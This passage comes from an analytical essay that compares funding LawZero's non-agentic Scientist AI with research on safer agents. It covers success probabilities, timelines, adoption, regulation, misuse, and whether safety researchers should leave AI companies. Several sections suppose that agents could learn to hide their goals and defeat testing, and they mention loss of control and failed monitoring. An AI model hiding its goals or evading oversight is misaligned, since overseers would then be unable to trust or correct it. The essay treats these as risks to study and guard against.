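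The comparison also depends heavily on how likely research on safer agents is to work. Someone who thinks agents will learn to hide their goals might put the chance of success at 1% instead of 10%. The overall chance for safer agents would then be about 0.7%, less than half that of the full Scientist AI. Much of the disagreement about priorities probably comes from different estimates of whether this research will work, and current tests of agents can't show which estimate is right.

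These totals still don't determine where the next US$100 million should go, because a funder needs to know what the extra money would change. Suppose it would raise the full system's chance of being ready from 25% to 35%. Its overall chance would then rise by

0.3 × 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.6 percentage points.

If the same money raised the chance that research on safer agents works from 10% to 10.5%, the overall gain would be

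0.005 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36 percentage points.

The predictor would be the better use of this money, despite its lower overall chance of success, unless the money raised agent safety's chance of working by more than about 0.83 percentage points. Nobody has measured how much the money would help either approach, but small research programmes often have cheap opportunities that larger ones have already taken. That advantage should shrink as LawZero grows.

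It also helps to fund approaches that could fail for different reasons. If agents learn to hide their goals, many projects that rely on testing those agents could fail together, while a predictor trained differently might still work. This supports Bengio's argument for trying several methods, although it doesn't determine how much funding each should get.

### Would it be ready in time?

According to 80,000 Hours, critics argue that frontier AI is advancing so quickly, and costs so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late. The products LawZero plans to demonstrate in 2027 would only be early guardrails. If a full system takes four years to match the best agents of 2026, people will compare it with the agents of 2030.

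The 25% and 75% in the table could come from a simple model. Suppose dangerous agents are equally likely to arrive at any time in the next eight years, a guardrail takes two years to build, and the full system takes six. The guardrail is ready first if the agents arrive in the last six of those years, which has a 75% chance, and the full system is ready first if they arrive in the last two, which has a 25% chance.

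If governments or companies delayed dangerous agents by a year, the full system's chance of being ready in time would rise to 37.5%, and its overall chance of success would rise from 1.5% to 2.25%. The gain would be the same if LawZero finished a year early. Bengio wants both a slowdown and faster research, and his most urgent request to companies is that they stop using AI systems they can't trust to design the next generation.

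When Wiblin pressed Bengio on timing, Bengio replied that he couldn't accept even a 1% chance of everyone dying, so refusing to try a promising method because it might fail would be irrational. This is a good reason to fund LawZero, but it doesn't justify taking money from other safety work, because the same reasoning applies to every method with a reasonable chance of preventing a catastrophe, including research on safer agents.

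He also replies that developers could keep most of today's techniques and build the system in stages. That would help if companies cooperated, since they already have trained models, engineers and data centres. Without their cooperation, LawZero would need to raise the billions itself.

### Would companies adopt it without regulation?

Bengio believes Scientist AI might be more capable than current systems as well as more honest. Wiblin was sceptical, because companies would then have a strong reason to invest in it, and they hadn't. Bengio thought they didn't understand the method, as he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition kept them focused on small improvements to what they already do. He published the theory that summer, so the first explanation is weaker now.

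The second could remain true for years. Wiblin pointed out that a leading company that moved 20% of its staff to Scientist AI would fall behind if the method failed. A company that was already losing might find the risk more attractive, because success could put it ahead of its rivals. Bengio found this plausible, but neither named a company that might try it.

Commercial pressure may also help. Large insurers have been reluctant to cover losses caused by AI, and a researcher at the consultancy KPMG Canada told Patriquin that the gap in trust is widening. Customers who worry about liability could pay for a guardrail even if no law required one. Patriquin also cites a forecast that the market for products that manage AI risk will reach US$21 billion by 2035. That market includes many kinds of monitoring, though, and businesses would mainly pay to prevent losses they could be sued for. The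 price they would pay would not fully reflect the risk of a disaster large enough to destroy both the company and its insurer.

Regulation could change this calculation. If a law raised the full system's chance of adoption from 20% to 60%, its overall chance of success would triple to 4.5%. But Bengio wrote in October that he didn't believe governments were on track to regulate sufficiently in time, so LawZero can't count on such a law.

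Aguirre's ban would change it even more. With no general agents to compete against and no deadline set by their development, the full system's chances of being ready and of being adopted might both rise to 90%, which would make its overall chance of success about 24%. But a ban that held would also remove much of the danger that Scientist AI is supposed to prevent. Predictors would be valuable mainly for keeping some benefits of advanced AI without agents.

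Getting countries to agree to such a ban would be difficult. The essay's website, Keep The Future Human, compares the ban to existing limits on nuclear technology and weapons of mass destruction. Bengio's appeal gives a less encouraging example from 1946, when the United States offered to place atomic weapons under international control. The plan collapsed within a year because neither side would leave the arms race first.

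### Misuse and concentration of power

LawZero's safety argument doesn't cover people who use a system to do harm. Bengio told Wiblin that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship was "probably even more likely" than loss of control, partly because he now sees a way to avoid loss of control. Such a group could use AI to watch the population, shape public opinion, find its opponents and develop weapons. Someone could also remove the guardrail, or tell an AI to fend for itself.

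This affects how much any technical method can achieve. Suppose loss of control makes up 40% of the total risk of catastrophe, and misuse and concentrated power make up the rest. In the earlier example, the full Scientist AI would then reduce total risk by an expected 0.6% instead of 1.5%, and safer agents would reduce it by about 2.9% instead of 7.2%. The ratio between them stays the same, but work on laws and international agreements looks better than before relative to both.

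Predictors might also affect the risk of dictatorship directly. An honest predictor could be very useful to a regime trying to identify people likely to organise a protest. But a regime with only predictors would still need officials and soldiers to carry out its plans, and some of them might refuse. Agents could do much of that work instead. Non-agentic AI may therefore be somewhat safer in this respect, but the advantage would shrink if LawZero built the capable agent it is planning.

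Bengio proposes an international agreement to develop advanced AI safely, not use it to dominate others, and share its benefits. It would start with a group of countries if the whole world won't join. He also prefers control of powerful AI to be spread among many parties, because companies and countries competing for it have an incentive to skimp on safety.

LawZero's funding raises a small version of this problem. According to Riehl, LawZero is a nonprofit partly to insulate it from market and government pressure. But if Canada and Germany pay the full amount, they will have supplied roughly 85% of its known funding. Two funders with different interests are probably better than one, and neither has a reason to want an unsafe product. However, Solomon has said he wants the next generation of AI built "on Canadian terms", which isn't quite the same as sharing control with the rest of the world.

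### Should safety researchers leave AI companies?

In his October appeal, Bengio asked researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He argued that safety work there isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He quoted Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic and described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues. Coxon said they had accepted that the race would continue and were trying to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

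Those colleagues may still be doing useful work. People already use agents on an enormous scale, so a better monitor or training method can prevent harm within months, even if no one builds a Scientist AI. OpenAI's monitoring failed to stop the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and people with access to OpenAI's systems were best placed to fix it. Bengio acknowledges that company researchers have far more information and resources than outsiders.

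The effect of a safety researcher leaving an AI company depends on who takes over their work. If the company hires someone equally good, it loses little, and LawZero or another organisation gains a researcher. If nobody replaces them, agents that millions of people use may become less safe. If many safety staff left together, the company might struggle to launch a risky model, which would support Bengio's aim of slowing the race, but it might also carry on without them.

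The two kinds of work also overlap, because people who have seen how companies' agents fail would be especially useful for building LawZero's guardrail. Sam Ramadori, LawZero's executive director, told Patriquin that the team would celebrate if everyone else's models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product.

LawZero couldn't hire everyone who might answer the appeal, at least not soon. It had about 40 staff in July 2026 and hoped to reach 100 within a year, which leaves room for around 60 more people, including engineers and administrators. Bengio describes LawZero as part of a small community of organisations that don't answer to shareholders, so many researchers who leave their jobs would have to join one of the others. Some of those organisations may work on making agents safer, and researchers who joined them for that work would not add to the effort on predictors.
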